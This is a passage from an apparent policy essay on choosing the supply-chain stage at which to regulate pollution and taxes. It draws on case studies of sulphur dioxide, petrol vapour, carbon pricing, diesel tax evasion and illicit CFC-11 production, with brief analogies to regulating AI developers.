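A power station can reduce its sulphur dioxide emissions by buying coal with less sulphur, which lowers *F*, or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the smoke and lowers *r*. Mansur observes that a charge on the sulphur in coal would have encouraged only the switch to cleaner coal. Many American power stations installed scrubbers because of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which limited emissions themselves, so an input rule might have been quite costly, though Mansur does not estimate the cost.

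Congress had made the opposite mistake in 1977. Aldy and colleagues describe a requirement that new coal-fired power stations cut their sulphur dioxide by 90 per cent, a figure based on what scrubbers could do. That fixes *r* and gives a station little reason to buy cleaner coal. Suppose one station burns coal with 40 kilograms of sulphur per tonne and removes 90 per cent of it, leaving 4 kilograms. It complies, while a station that burns coal with 6 kilograms per tonne and removes half does not, even though it leaves only 3 kilograms.

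The 1977 rule applied at the power station, where the pollution occurred, but it still left out a cheap way to reduce it. So applying a rule at the right stage is not enough if it regulates the wrong quantity. The 1990 programme aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions to half their 1980 level. It could let firms choose the method because monitors in the chimneys could measure emissions.

### Petrol vapour and ozone

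Ground-level ozone, a main ingredient of smog, forms when volatile organic compounds (VOCs) react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight. Petrol gives off many VOCs, some almost 80 times more reactive than others. From 1989 the federal government limited how readily petrol could evaporate in summer. In 1995 it added a stricter standard, "reformulated gasoline", for areas with bad ozone problems. Both rules limited VOCs as a group. In 1996 California also limited particular compounds that are especially prone to forming ozone.

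Under a group limit, a refiner must remove a certain amount of vapour but can choose which kind. Butane is the cheapest to remove, but it forms little ozone. The reactive compounds, olefins and aromatics, cost more to remove. Suppose a fuel gives off 80 units of a mild compound, each producing 1 unit of ozone, and 20 units of a reactive compound, each producing 20, for a total of 480 units of ozone. A refiner ordered to cut vapour by 15 units can comply by removing the mild compound, which lowers ozone by 3 per cent, or the reactive one, which lowers it by more than 60 per cent.

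Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011), in *Clearing the Air?*, measured the rules' actual effect on ozone in two ways. Because counties came under different rules at different times, they could compare changes in summer ozone at monitors in stricter counties with changes at monitors under the basic federal limit. They also looked for a sudden drop in ozone at each monitor on the date a new rule began. This method suits ozone unusually well because a new fuel affects every car at once and ozone breaks down overnight, so any effect should appear immediately.

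Neither method found an effect from the basic limit on evaporation. In the comparison between counties, federal reformulated petrol reduced ozone by about 3 per cent and Californian petrol by about 9 per cent. When Auffhammer and Kellogg looked for sudden drops in ozone, they found that the federal fuel had lowered it in some places, but they traced this to lower nitrogen oxides, not to the VOC limits. Californian petrol cut ozone by 16 per cent in the Los Angeles and San Diego area, which had the state's worst air.

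The Californian rule did not work everywhere, though. Ozone needs both VOCs and nitrogen oxides to form, so where nitrogen oxides are scarce, removing VOCs makes little difference. Trees also give off VOCs, in some rural areas more than people do. The damage from a litre of petrol therefore depends on where it evaporates as well as what is in it, and even a well-designed limit on fuel can only partly allow for location.

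The federal rule was much cheaper than California's. In an article for the magazine Resources, Auffhammer and Kellogg put the cost of the flexible federal standards at 1 to 1.5 cents a gallon, against 8 to 11 cents for California's. But drivers outside California paid more than $500 million a year for very little benefit. A rough calculation in the same article suggests that the lives California's rule saved were worth more than the rule cost.

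There is also some direct evidence on health. Aldy and colleagues describe a study by Marcus that compared Californian neighbourhoods near motorways with those farther away, before and after 1996. Hospital visits for asthma among children fell by 8 per cent, or about 1,450 a year.

Auffhammer, one of the original researchers, later repeated the ozone analysis with Aldy, using newly assembled data. For the years up to 2003, *Localizing Environmental Regulation* (Aldy and Auffhammer, 2023) found that federal reformulated petrol cut ozone by 3 to 5 per cent and Californian petrol by 8 to 15 per cent. It also found some signs that the limit on evaporation cut ozone by 2 to 4 per cent. The rules still rank in the same order, but the original conclusion that the federal standards "did not improve air quality" now looks a little too harsh.

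The evidence after 2003 is less clear. Aldy and Auffhammer found no benefit from federal reformulated petrol between 2004 and 2020, probably because cars had become much cleaner. A 22 per cent cut in nitrogen oxides removes 132 milligrams a mile from the emissions of a car that just meets the limit for 2000, but only about 15 from those of a typical 2010 model. They conclude that the benefits persisted in California, because ozone reductions there remained large in most of their models. But there was no significant effect in the model they prefer, and California was tightening its exhaust standards over the same years. The case for the Californian rule therefore rests mainly on evidence from before 2004.

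The results for various local fuel standards outside California are an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to regulate by proxy. In counties with these fuels, estimated VOC emissions from petrol vehicles fell by 23 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 17 per cent between 1990 and 2002, yet ozone monitors showed no clear improvement. The emissions figures come from the EPA's computer models, so some of the reductions may not have happened. Either way, a regulator who looked only at estimated emissions would have concluded that the standards were working.

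The EPA was in much the same position when it wrote the federal standard. It forecast how far reformulated petrol would reduce VOCs but did not estimate the effect on ozone.

### The cheapest way to comply

The petrol studies suggest testing any proxy by asking whether the cheapest way to comply with it reduces the harm. Firms will usually find that way, and they do nothing wrong by using it if the law permits it. The federal limits on VOCs failed this test because firms could comply by removing butane, which was cheap but did almost nothing to reduce the harm. A limit on lead per gallon passed because the cheap methods all removed lead.

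Limits on sulphur in petrol should also work, since a refiner can't meet them by removing something else, and sulphur makes exhaust controls less effective. Using methods similar to Auffhammer and Kellogg's, Li, Lu and Wang found that China's stricter petrol standards significantly improved air quality, including ozone levels.

A regulator can often apply the test before issuing a rule. When the EPA prepared its 1985 lead limits, it used a computer model of the refining industry that finds the cheapest way to make a given set of fuels. It ran the model with the old limit and a tighter one, and took the difference in refining costs as the cost of the tighter limit. A similar model with enough detail on the compounds in petrol could also have predicted that refiners would remove butane.

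The cheapest way to comply with a rule can cause a new harm. Refiners making reformulated petrol had to add an ingredient containing oxygen but could choose which one. EESI, an American energy and environment institute, reports that MTBE, a petroleum product, had an 87 per cent share by the late 1990s (2016). MTBE then leaked into groundwater, and a number of states banned it. A regulator who checked only whether MTBE helped the fuel burn cleanly would have missed the risk to groundwater.

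When a proxy fails the test, the regulator can narrow it, as California did, or move the rule closer to the harm. Narrowing the proxy made California's petrol several times as expensive to clean up and required the state to know which compounds to target. Flexible rules let firms use knowledge that the regulator lacks, and they work well when every unit of the regulated quantity does about the same damage, as with lead.

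AI regulators will rarely have a proxy that good. Suppose a law required developers of image generators to remove a tenth of the explicit pictures from their training data. The cheapest way to comply would be to delete those easiest to find, and the model might still learn to produce explicit images from the rest.

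## How many parties must be supervised, and at what cost

Nearly all the carbon in American fossil fuel passes through a few thousand firms. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) looked for the cheapest place to collect a US tax on greenhouse gases, about 80 per cent of which came from fossil fuels. Petroleum went through 146 refineries, and coal came from 1,438 mines. Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93 per cent of production. That makes about 2,100 taxpayers before adding importers, and an earlier draft of the paper, *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009), put the total at fewer than 3,000. The count depends heavily on the unit regulated, since there were about 900 times as many gas wells as main operators.

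The number of upstream sites has since fallen to roughly 1,200, according to *Accounting burden in carbon tax, cap and trade, CBAM* (Tsai, 2026). These sites handle fuel responsible for about 76 per cent of US greenhouse gas emissions. Regulating large power stations and factories instead would involve at least 8,000 facilities and cover only about 41 per cent of emissions, because it would miss cars, homes and small businesses. The EU's first emissions trading system, which works at this level, covered roughly 12,000 facilities and about 40 per cent of the EU's greenhouse gases, according to *Carbon Taxation in the EU* (Weisbach, 2012).

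Regulating further upstream doesn't always reduce the number of parties to supervise, though. The United States had 1,470 coal-fired generating units and 1,438 coal mines, so a tax on power stations would have been no harder to run than a tax on mines. Metcalf and Weisbach preferred to tax the mines mainly because mines also leak methane, so one taxpayer could be charged for both methane and carbon dioxide.

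Outside fossil fuels, the number of parties begins to limit what a tax can cover. American landfills and American cattle gave off almost the same amount of methane in 2006, each equivalent to about 126 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. There were about 1,800 landfills, so the average one emitted some 70,000 tonnes. A farm with 100 cattle might emit 130 tonnes. If checking either cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), supervision would add 7 cents a tonne at the landfill and $38 a tonne at the farm. Metcalf and Weisbach would tax landfills on their measured emissions. For cattle, they suggest a flat charge per animal, based on average emissions for a few types, with a discount for farmers who can prove they use approved feed.

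Metcalf and Weisbach admit they had no data on administrative costs and relied on judgement. Others have done the same. An explainer from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, says that upstream regulation usually covers more emissions at fewer firms and "is therefore assumed to be administratively simpler". Finding out what supervision costs takes a survey, which is harder than counting refineries.

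### The cost of compliance in Sweden

Some Swedish firms had to comply with an upstream and a downstream carbon scheme at the same time. Since 1991 Sweden has taxed carbon dioxide through the firms that produce, import or store fuel, which add the tax to the price their customers pay. Since 2005 large power stations and factories have also had to hand over a permit for each tonne they emit, under the EU's trading system.

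In 2013 two economists, working with the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, surveyed all 379 firms that had been under either scheme the year before. They asked what each firm spent on monitoring, reporting and verification. Of the 130 firms that replied, 67 were under both schemes, 23 under the tax alone and 40 under trading alone.

The 67 firms subject to both the tax and trading are the most informative, because comparing a firm with itself removes differences in size and industry. On average they spent 34 working days a year on the tax and 51 on trading. The economists valued that time at about €44 an hour, added the fees firms paid to outsiders, and divided the total by each firm's emissions where they had the data. The median cost was €0.26 a tonne under the tax and €1.31 under trading.

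The tax applied to 223 firms and the trading system to 264, so this comparison does not prove that regulating fewer parties is cheaper. In Mansur's formula, *n* was nearly the same for both systems, but *k* was very different.

One reason is that the trading system requires every firm to pay an accredited outsider to verify its report each year, while the Swedish Tax Agency mostly relies on random audits. Outside fees made up 39 per cent of the cost of trading and 6 per cent of the cost of the tax. These fees can't explain the whole difference, because the median cost of staff time was also higher under trading, at €0.63 a tonne compared with €0.22 under the tax. Some of that time probably went on preparing for the verifier. The tax was more demanding in one respect, because it required reports every month instead of once a year.

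The trading system counts emissions from raw materials as well as fuel, which could have made its reports harder to prepare. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference in cost, because about 99 per cent of the emissions from the firms under both schemes came from burning fuel. The comparison may even overstate the tax's cost per tonne, because it divides the cost by only the carbon dioxide these firms emitted themselves, although a fuel depot also has to account for the fuel it sells to others.

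The number of supervised parties matters more when we consider how much each scheme covers. The Swedish sectors in the trading system produced about 35 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide. To cover motorists and heated homes in the same way, the government would have had to supervise millions more parties. The tax already covered much of that fuel through 223 firms, and the fuel's buyers had no forms to fill in.

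Only a third of the firms surveyed replied, and those with high costs may have been keener to answer. Earlier estimates for the trading system were far lower, at 4 to 8 cents a tonne on average, though they came from its first years. The survey also left out what the two government agencies spent, which a legislator would need to know. Some of the extra cost of trading may be worth paying to prevent under-reporting. When firms under-report their emissions, they need fewer permits, so the price of a permit falls and every other firm has less reason to cut pollution.

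Under both schemes, cost per tonne was highest for the smallest emitters, because much of the paperwork is the same for firms of any size. This is a good argument for a size threshold. EU law lets governments exclude small emitters from the trading system if another policy achieves an equivalent emissions reduction.

### Fuel suppliers in the EU's second system

When the EU decided to put a carbon price on road transport and buildings, it could not realistically issue permits to drivers and households, so it created a second trading system and placed the duty on fuel suppliers. The system is due to become fully operational in 2028, according to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*. The EU's Council and Parliament agreed in March 2026 to delay it from 2027, reports ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading.

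The Commission expected about 11,400 regulated firms, in figures reported by the law firm HFW: 7,000 oil tax warehouses, 1,400 gas suppliers and 3,000 coal suppliers. That is a tiny fraction of the number of cars and boilers in the EU, but it is close to the number of facilities in the first system and far more than the number of European refineries. This is partly because the EU now has two systems side by side, and refinery operators can't easily tell whether a given tonne of fuel will go to a factory that already needs permits or to a filling station that doesn't. Weisbach warned in 2012 that this sort of problem would prevent a dual system from being fully upstream, and argued for a single system. The tax warehouse is a compromise, with the practical advantage that governments already collect fuel duty there.

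The second system also keeps the administrative requirements that seem to have made the first one expensive. Suppliers need a permit and an approved monitoring plan, they report every year, and since 2026 an accredited verifier has had to check their figures. The Swedish results suggest that these suppliers will face higher costs than they would under a fuel tax, even though both apply at much the same stage of the supply chain.

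### Farms or processors in New Zealand

Agriculture produces about half of New Zealand's greenhouse gases, mostly methane from the digestion of cattle and sheep. From 2019 the country argued over whether to charge farmers or the companies that process their meat and milk. Charging processors by the amount of product they received would be simple, but a farmer who bought low-methane feed would pay the same as a neighbour who did nothing.

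An official advisory body, the Interim Climate Change Committee, recommended charging farms for livestock emissions by 2025 and charging processors in the meantime. Processors already reported their emissions, so a charge on them could start in about a year. The government instead formed a partnership with farming bodies and Māori organisations to design an alternative. Parliament set a 2025 deadline, with a charge on processors as the fallback.

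*Agricultural emissions pricing options* (2022), a consultation paper from the He Waka Eke Noa partnership, gave figures for the options. Under the middle option, processors would pay the emissions price, but farmers could sign contracts that rewarded them for cutting emissions.

| Who would pay | Yearly running cost (NZ$) | Set-up cost (NZ$) | Extra methane cut by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, in the existing trading scheme | 10 million | 3 million | Under 1% from the price alone |
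| Processors, with optional farm contracts | 39–66 million | 79–129 million | Up to 3.9% |
| Farms | 80–96 million | 124–149 million | Up to 4.3% |

The last two rows assume that the government would spend the revenue on helping farmers cut emissions, which accounts for most of the projected reduction. They also show that the administrative savings from charging processors shrink quickly once individual farms can claim rewards, because someone then has to examine each farm.

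Charging farms would have cost NZ$14 million to NZ$57 million a year more to run than the middle option. New Zealand's agricultural emissions are around 40 million tonnes. Even if all of them, not just the methane, fell by the extra 0.4 percentage points, the saving would be only 160,000 tonnes. The additional administration alone would then cost about NZ$90 to NZ$360 per tonne saved.

That calculation slightly understates the case for the farm charge, which would also have rewarded farmers who had already cut their emissions and given the rest a reason to adopt new ways of cutting theirs as they became available. The Ministry for the Environment's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022) preferred a basic version of the charge, although its own analysis found similar benefit-cost ratios for all the options. The NZ Herald also reported fears that the government could not build a computer system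 to handle separate calculations for more than 20,000 farms.

The government planned to make farms report emissions from late 2024 and pay for them from late 2025, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Agricultural Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting and Levy System Final Policy Decisions*, but neither happened. A new government shut down the partnership in 2024 and took farming out of the trading scheme, which also removed the fallback. In October 2025 it announced that it would not tax agricultural methane, because a tax might close farms and send production overseas (quoted in Ministry for the Environment, 2025). It is relying instead on new technology and incentives from processors. The Ministry's *Further 2050 target advice* had estimated that dropping the charge without replacing it would add 10.6 million tonnes to the shortfall in the country's third emissions budget.

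After six years of argument about whom to charge, New Zealand charged nobody. The reasons the government gave in 2025 were about jobs and exports, and they would have applied to a charge on processors too. So although that charge could have been running by about 2020, the search for a more accurate rule may not be why New Zealand ended up without one. The decision may not be final. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the prime minister now needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office.

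### Farm runoff in the United States

American water law shows what can happen when a regulator faces more sources than it can license. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit for every "point source", such as a pipe or a ditch, that discharges pollution into the country's waters. Read literally, the requirement covered many farm ditches. The EPA exempted most irrigated farms, most forestry and many storm drains, and an environmental group sued. The agency told the court that forestry alone might have more than 300,000 point sources, and that there were about 100,000 separate storm sewers.

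In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had no power to exempt these sources from permits. The judges acknowledged the agency's workload but pointed out that it could issue a general permit, a single set of conditions for many similar sources in an area, instead of writing each permit individually. Congress then changed the law to exempt water draining from irrigated fields in 1977 and rainwater running off farmland in 1987. Large feedlots can still need permits, but for ordinary fields the states rely heavily on voluntary programmes and subsidies. The EPA has long listed agriculture as a leading cause of pollution in American rivers.

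Farms were also hard to regulate because rain washes fertiliser off a whole field, so there is often no single place to put a meter, and because farmers had influential allies in Congress. Still, the court's answer, the general permit, is useful well beyond water pollution. It can bring thousands of small parties under a rule at little cost, although someone still has to check that they follow it.

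Regulating fertiliser upstream would avoid the need to supervise farms. The Interim Climate Change Committee recommended charging New Zealand's fertiliser manufacturers and importers for nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil gives off, arguing that this would provide the same incentives as charging farms. Metcalf and Weisbach are more doubtful, because emissions depend on the soil and how farmers manage it, and a charge on artificial fertiliser might lead farmers to spread more manure, which also releases the gas. The committee is right that an upstream charge would give farmers the same incentive to buy less fertiliser, but it can't reward them for using the same amount more carefully.

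### Questions to ask of any stage

The first step is to count the firms a rule would cover and estimate how much of the activity the largest ones account for. A stage with 10,000 firms is manageable if 50 of them do nearly all the business and harm grows with a firm's size. Harm does grow with size for carbon, but this is less safe to assume for AI, where a small company can build a nudification app that does a lot of damage.

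A regulator also needs to know how quickly new parties appear. New Zealand has many farms, but they stay where they are, so the list changes little from year to year. Suppose an office can inspect 200 firms a year. It can easily handle a stage with 150 firms and five newcomers annually. If the number of firms instead doubles every year, there will be 1,200 after three years, and the office will be able to inspect only one in six that year. The number of downstream AI developers could grow this fast because adapting an existing model takes little capital, whereas chip factories take years to build.

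The cost of supervision also depends on how much it costs to check each party, so a stage with 20 parties could cost more to supervise than one with 200. Sweden's two schemes covered similar numbers of firms, yet one cost the typical firm five times as much per tonne. A fuel supplier's sales records already contain most of what it has to prove. Showing that a hiring program treats applicants fairly takes much more work, and the developer may have to repeat it whenever the program changes.

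Finally, it matters whether an agency already deals with these parties. Metcalf and Weisbach thought a gas tax could sensibly fall on either operators or processing plants, but one advantage of operators was that they already paid state taxes on what they extracted, so the records existed. New Zealand's processors were also already reporting, which helps explain why their scheme would have cost NZ$3 million to set up, while the farm charge would have cost more than NZ$120 million. An existing agency may still lack the right skills. A tax inspector can compare a refinery's sales with its stocks, but would need very different training to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

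## Evasion at different stages of a supply chain

A rule that covers fewer parties should also be harder to evade, because inspectors can look at each one more closely. American diesel taxes are the most direct test of this idea. States have collected their taxes on diesel for road use from filling stations, from the distributors that deliver to them, or from the "prime suppliers" that hold fuel at large terminals after it leaves the refinery. Between 1986 and 2006, states moved the point of collection 29 times, 28 of them upstream.

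### Collecting the diesel tax

*Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013) used these changes to test the standard economic result that the price drivers pay does not depend on which firm hands the tax to the government. Economists who propose taxing carbon at the refinery often rely on this result. But it assumes that firms at every stage pay what they owe, or at least that they can all evade the tax equally easily.

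In 1986, 37 states collected their diesel tax from distributors and the rest collected it from filling stations. Michigan became the first to collect from prime suppliers, in January 1993. By the end of 2006, 20 states did so, and only New Jersey and Oregon still collected from filling stations. Because states changed in different years, Kopczuk and colleagues could compare diesel prices in a state before and after its change, using prices in other states in the same month to estimate what would have happened without it. They also adjusted for unemployment, taxes in neighbouring states and the demand for heating oil in cold weather.

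They found that a tax increase raised the pump price by more when the state collected the tax further upstream:

| Who hands over the tax | Rise in the pump price after a 10-cent tax increase |
|---|---|
| Filling station | 8.8 cents |
| Distributor | 9.8 cents |
| Prime supplier | 10.9 cents |

The figure for prime suppliers is statistically indistinguishable from 10 cents, which would mean that drivers paid the whole tax. When the researchers allowed the effect of taxes to vary from year to year, the estimates for distributors and prime suppliers were almost the same. The clearest difference is therefore between filling stations and the distributors and prime suppliers above them.

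Evasion would explain why the price rises less when filling stations are responsible. Suppose a station sells 1,000 gallons, the tax is 20 cents a gallon, and the station hides 12 per cent of its sales. It owes $200 but pays $176, so it needs to add only 17.6 cents to the price of each gallon to cover the tax (ignoring whatever it spends on hiding the sales). If its rivals can do the same, competition will push the price down to that level. In the simplest model in the paper, where stations are identical and new ones can open freely,

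$$\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta t} = 1 - \frac{e}{q}$$

Here *p* is the pump price, *t* is the tax per gallon, *e* is the number of gallons a station hides and *q* is the number it sells. A price rise of 8.8 cents for every 10 cents of tax would mean that stations hid about 12 per cent of their sales. This figure is rough, since the margin of error on the price estimate means the hidden share could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 per cent.

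The volume of fuel on which states collected tax is stronger evidence. When a state stopped collecting from filling stations, that volume rose by 6.7 per cent if collection moved to distributors and by 8.2 per cent if it moved to prime suppliers. Diesel also became more expensive, which wouldn't lead drivers to buy more of it, so stations had probably already been selling the extra gallons without declaring them. The gain may be somewhat smaller, because a simpler comparison of averages shows that states collecting from filling stations were only about 3 per cent behind the others before they switched. Moving collection from distributors to prime suppliers had no detectable effect on the volume.

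States did not choose at random when to move the point of collection, and a state that moved it upstream might have hired more auditors at the same time. The effect of taxes on prices shifted when the point of collection did, with no sign of an earlier trend, so a gradual change in the fuel market is an unlikely explanation. A simultaneous crackdown on evasion is harder to rule out. Kopczuk and colleagues also report that differences in wholesale prices account for the whole difference in pump prices when prime suppliers pay the tax, which is consistent with suppliers passing it on, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that wholesale prices explain none of the difference. The published version of the study, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (2016), reaches the same main conclusions about prices and revenue.

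Filling stations were hard to police partly because there were so many of them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census* (2000) counted 126,889, or more than 90 for each of the 1,343 fuel terminals that Kopczuk and colleagues report. Filling stations are also much easier to open than terminals, which need large sites and permits. In Kopczuk and colleagues' model, a higher tax draws in owners who are good at hiding sales, and the lower prices that follow drive out some of the honest ones. The model also predicts that firms skilled at evasion will lobby to have the tax collected at their own stage, so a legislator might be suspicious of an industry that volunteers to be the obligated party.

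### What upstream collection misses

Some kinds of fuel tax evasion are easier to catch at the filling station than earlier in the supply chain. Diesel and heating oil are almost the same product, but heating oil is exempt from the road tax. A terminal or distributor that sells both can plausibly claim that a load of road diesel went to heat houses. A filling station can't easily make that claim, because nearly everything it sells as diesel goes into vehicles.

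Distributors can also lie about where fuel is going. They can buy it tax-free for export to another state and then sell it in the original state, or buy it in a low-tax state and sell it to stations in a high-tax one. The state of sale is obvious if the tax is due at the pump.

Distributors can also evade the tax through a "daisy chain". A distributor sells fuel on paper to a dummy company, which sells it to another, and so on until the fuel reaches a filling station. By the time an auditor works out which company owed the tax, that company has disappeared. Federal officials moved collection of the federal diesel tax from retailers to distributors in 1988, then further up the supply chain to prime suppliers in 1994. Collecting from prime suppliers makes daisy chains harder to set up, because few dummy companies can pose as a fuel terminal.

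The best stage for preventing evasion depends on what firms are likely to lie about. Moving a fuel tax upstream reduces evasion when firms hide sales, but can increase it when they misstate the fuel's use or destination.

### Red dye

In October 1993 the federal government began requiring terminals to add red dye to untaxed diesel. An inspector who found red fuel in a lorry's tank knew without seeing any paperwork that the owner had not paid the road tax.

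Reported sales of diesel for road use rose by 25 to 30 per cent in the month the programme began, according to Kopczuk and colleagues. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, estimate the increase at 26 per cent and find that sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. The distance lorries drove did not rise by that much. If the whole increase was previously untaxed fuel, about a fifth of all road diesel (26 of every 126 gallons) had been escaping tax.

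Several other findings support this explanation. The jump was larger in states with higher taxes, where evasion paid better, and in states where audits were likely to cost more. Before the dye was introduced, heating-oil sales also responded less to the weather than expected, which is consistent with many buyers not using the oil for heating. Evasion also limited how much revenue a state could raise by increasing its tax. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that before 1993 a 10 per cent increase in the tax rate raised revenue by only about 6 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent if there had been no evasion.

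The dye seems to have brought much more fuel back into the tax system than moving collection away from filling stations did. It relied on two stages of the supply chain. About 1,300 terminals had to add the dye, few enough to supervise, and inspectors could check for it in any lorry they stopped. Because the dye was visible, even occasional checks were risky for drivers, so inspectors did not have to stop every lorry.

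Some evaders found ways around the dye. Marion and Muehlegger also found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which did not have to contain dye, rose after the programme started. Other evaders took fuel from terminals without injecting the dye, removed it afterwards or masked its colour. The initial jump in taxed sales therefore shows how much evasion there had been, but it may overstate how much the dye prevented in later years.

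### Secret production of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, but they damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty agreed in 1987, limits the production of CFCs instead of trying to control leaks from millions of refrigerators and buildings. A fairly small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and, as with lead in petrol, producing less means that less can escape into the air.

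The treaty has greatly reduced emissions of CFC-11, a CFC used mainly in foam. They fell from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The remaining emissions came largely from old products, which still contained about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, mostly in foam. The treaty's limit on new production gives owners of old buildings no reason to dispose of that foam safely.

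The limit also created an opportunity for smugglers. Developed countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996, but developing countries could continue until 2010, and owners of older American cars still wanted CFCs for their air conditioning. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in recycled CFCs remained legal. Customs officers had much the same difficulty as diesel auditors, since new and recycled CFCs were chemically identical and only the paperwork differed. Chip smugglers exploit similar gaps between countries' rules today.

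A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so emissions should have kept falling as the gas left in old foam leaked out. Montzka and colleagues measured the gas at remote stations and found that emissions had instead risen to about 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, roughly a quarter more than in the previous decade.

They had to rule out several innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, and their simulations could reproduce this only with higher emissions. Demolishing old buildings could also release CFC-11, but to explain the increase, old products would have had to leak twice as fast as they had 15 years earlier. The best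 remaining explanation was that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

Air measurements also gave evidence of where the CFC-11 came from. After 2012, high readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Rigby, Park and colleagues then used measurements from the region to trace a substantial fraction of the global increase to eastern China, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports. NOAA (2021), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, says most of it came from Shandong and Hebei provinces. The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but journalists and environmental campaigners had found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11.

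China's inspectors found banned substances in factories, but in far smaller amounts than the atmospheric data implied, according to idw, a German science news service. The authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. Global emissions then fell by 26 per cent in a year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about their level before 2012. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Montzka described it as a major test that the treaty appeared to have passed.

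The treaty passed only because scientists were measuring the air independently. Production reports showed nothing wrong, and factory inspections alone would have made the problem look tiny. A regulator who closely supervises 20 registered factories may learn nothing about an unregistered one, so having few known producers doesn't necessarily make a rule easy to enforce. A ban also makes secret production more profitable if people still want the product.

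Some upstream limits can work without an independent measurement downstream. American states collected more diesel tax after moving it upstream, without any new measurement at the pump. The tax had been evaded by known firms hiding sales, which firms higher up the chain found harder to do. Independent measurement is much more important when producers can operate without the regulator knowing they exist. It also has to be done by someone other than the regulated firms, since carmakers have falsified emissions tests that they ran themselves.

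Illegal production of CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect by measuring the atmosphere. The gas has no significant natural source and stays in the air for about half a century, and because legal production had almost stopped, scientists knew roughly how quickly its concentration should fall. Even so, the evidence was published about five years after emissions began to rise, and foam made in the meantime may keep releasing the gas for decades. Illegally copied model weights leave no comparable trace in the environment, so an AI regulator would need another way to detect them.

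### Leakage and reshuffling

A rule can also fail without anyone breaking the law, because the harmful activity can grow among parties the rule does not cover. This is called leakage. Suppose a state charges its own gas-fired power stations for their carbon, and they generate 1,000 megawatt-hours less in response, which saves 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If coal-fired stations across the border supply 600 megawatt-hours of the shortfall and emit a tonne for each, total emissions rise by 200 tonnes, even though the state would record a reduction of 400.

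Mansur calculates the extra damage from leakage as

$$\text{AddDmg} = \tau \times F \times r \times (Q_1 - Q_0)$$

where *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are the output of the unregulated firms before and after the rule. As in Mansur's cost model, *F* × *r* is the carbon they emit for each unit of output, and *τ* is the damage done by each tonne. If a tonne does $50 of damage, the coal-fired stations in the example add $30,000.

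Other things being equal, a regulator should therefore choose the stage at which unregulated firms are least able to expand. Petrol refineries, for example, take years to build, but existing foreign ones may have spare capacity, so a charge on domestic refineries needs a matching charge on imported petrol. Mansur adds that a narrowly defined rule may leak more, because the products it covers have closer substitutes. This is a drawback of narrowing a poor proxy, which is otherwise sensible. A regulator who targets one harmful compound has to consider what firms will use instead and whether the rule covers it.

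Reshuffling, by contrast, doesn't change production. Producers sell their clean goods to regulated buyers and their dirty goods to everyone else. Mansur draws on work by Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram for the main example, electricity.

California buys much of its electricity from other western states, so a charge on Californian power stations alone could cause leakage, as in the example above. One proposal was to regulate downstream, by making the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses account for the emissions from all the power they bought, wherever it came from.

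Suppose a neighbouring state has a hydroelectric dam and a coal-fired power station, each generating 100 units, and the coal station emits a tonne per unit. California buys 50 units from each, and other states buy the rest. When the rule begins, Californian retailers sign contracts for all 100 units from the dam, and the other states take all the coal power. California's recorded emissions from these imports fall from 50 tonnes to zero. But both plants run exactly as before, so total emissions stay at 100 tonnes.

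Electricity is especially prone to this because nobody can trace power through the grid from a particular generator to a particular house, so the "source" of a retailer's electricity depends largely on contracts. It can also happen with physical goods. If a country taxes imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, producers may send it their cleanest goods and sell the dirty ones elsewhere. Some biofuels are clean enough to be worth redirecting in the same way.

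The scope for reshuffling depends on how much clean supply already exists compared with what the regulated buyers need. If California wanted 150 units in the example, the dam could supply only 100, so the retailers would have to report some coal power, use less electricity or pay for new clean generation. A rule that covers most of the market is therefore harder to satisfy by reshuffling than one that covers a small part of it.

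Supporters of regulating electricity retailers had argued that it would solve leakage, cost consumers less and encourage energy efficiency. *Upstream vs. Downstream CO2 Trading* (Hobbs, Bushnell and Wolak, 2010) concluded that these benefits were too speculative to justify the extra administration and the risk to electricity markets. If the system covers every generator and consumer, regulating retailers is equivalent to giving generators emission permits under various rules, and does not necessarily cost less. California eventually placed the duty on in-state power stations and electricity importers. Importers can still reshuffle, so the state also had to write rules against it.

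AI companies could reshuffle too. A developer that already sells two models, one with strong safeguards and one without, could offer only the safer model in countries that require safeguards and keep selling the other elsewhere. Regulators in those countries would see full compliance, even though the developer had not made either model safer.

### Signs of evasion

Cheating, leakage and reshuffling all leave traces that a regulator can look for:

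- Independent measurements disagree with what firms or governments report. This was how scientists discovered the secret production of CFC-11.
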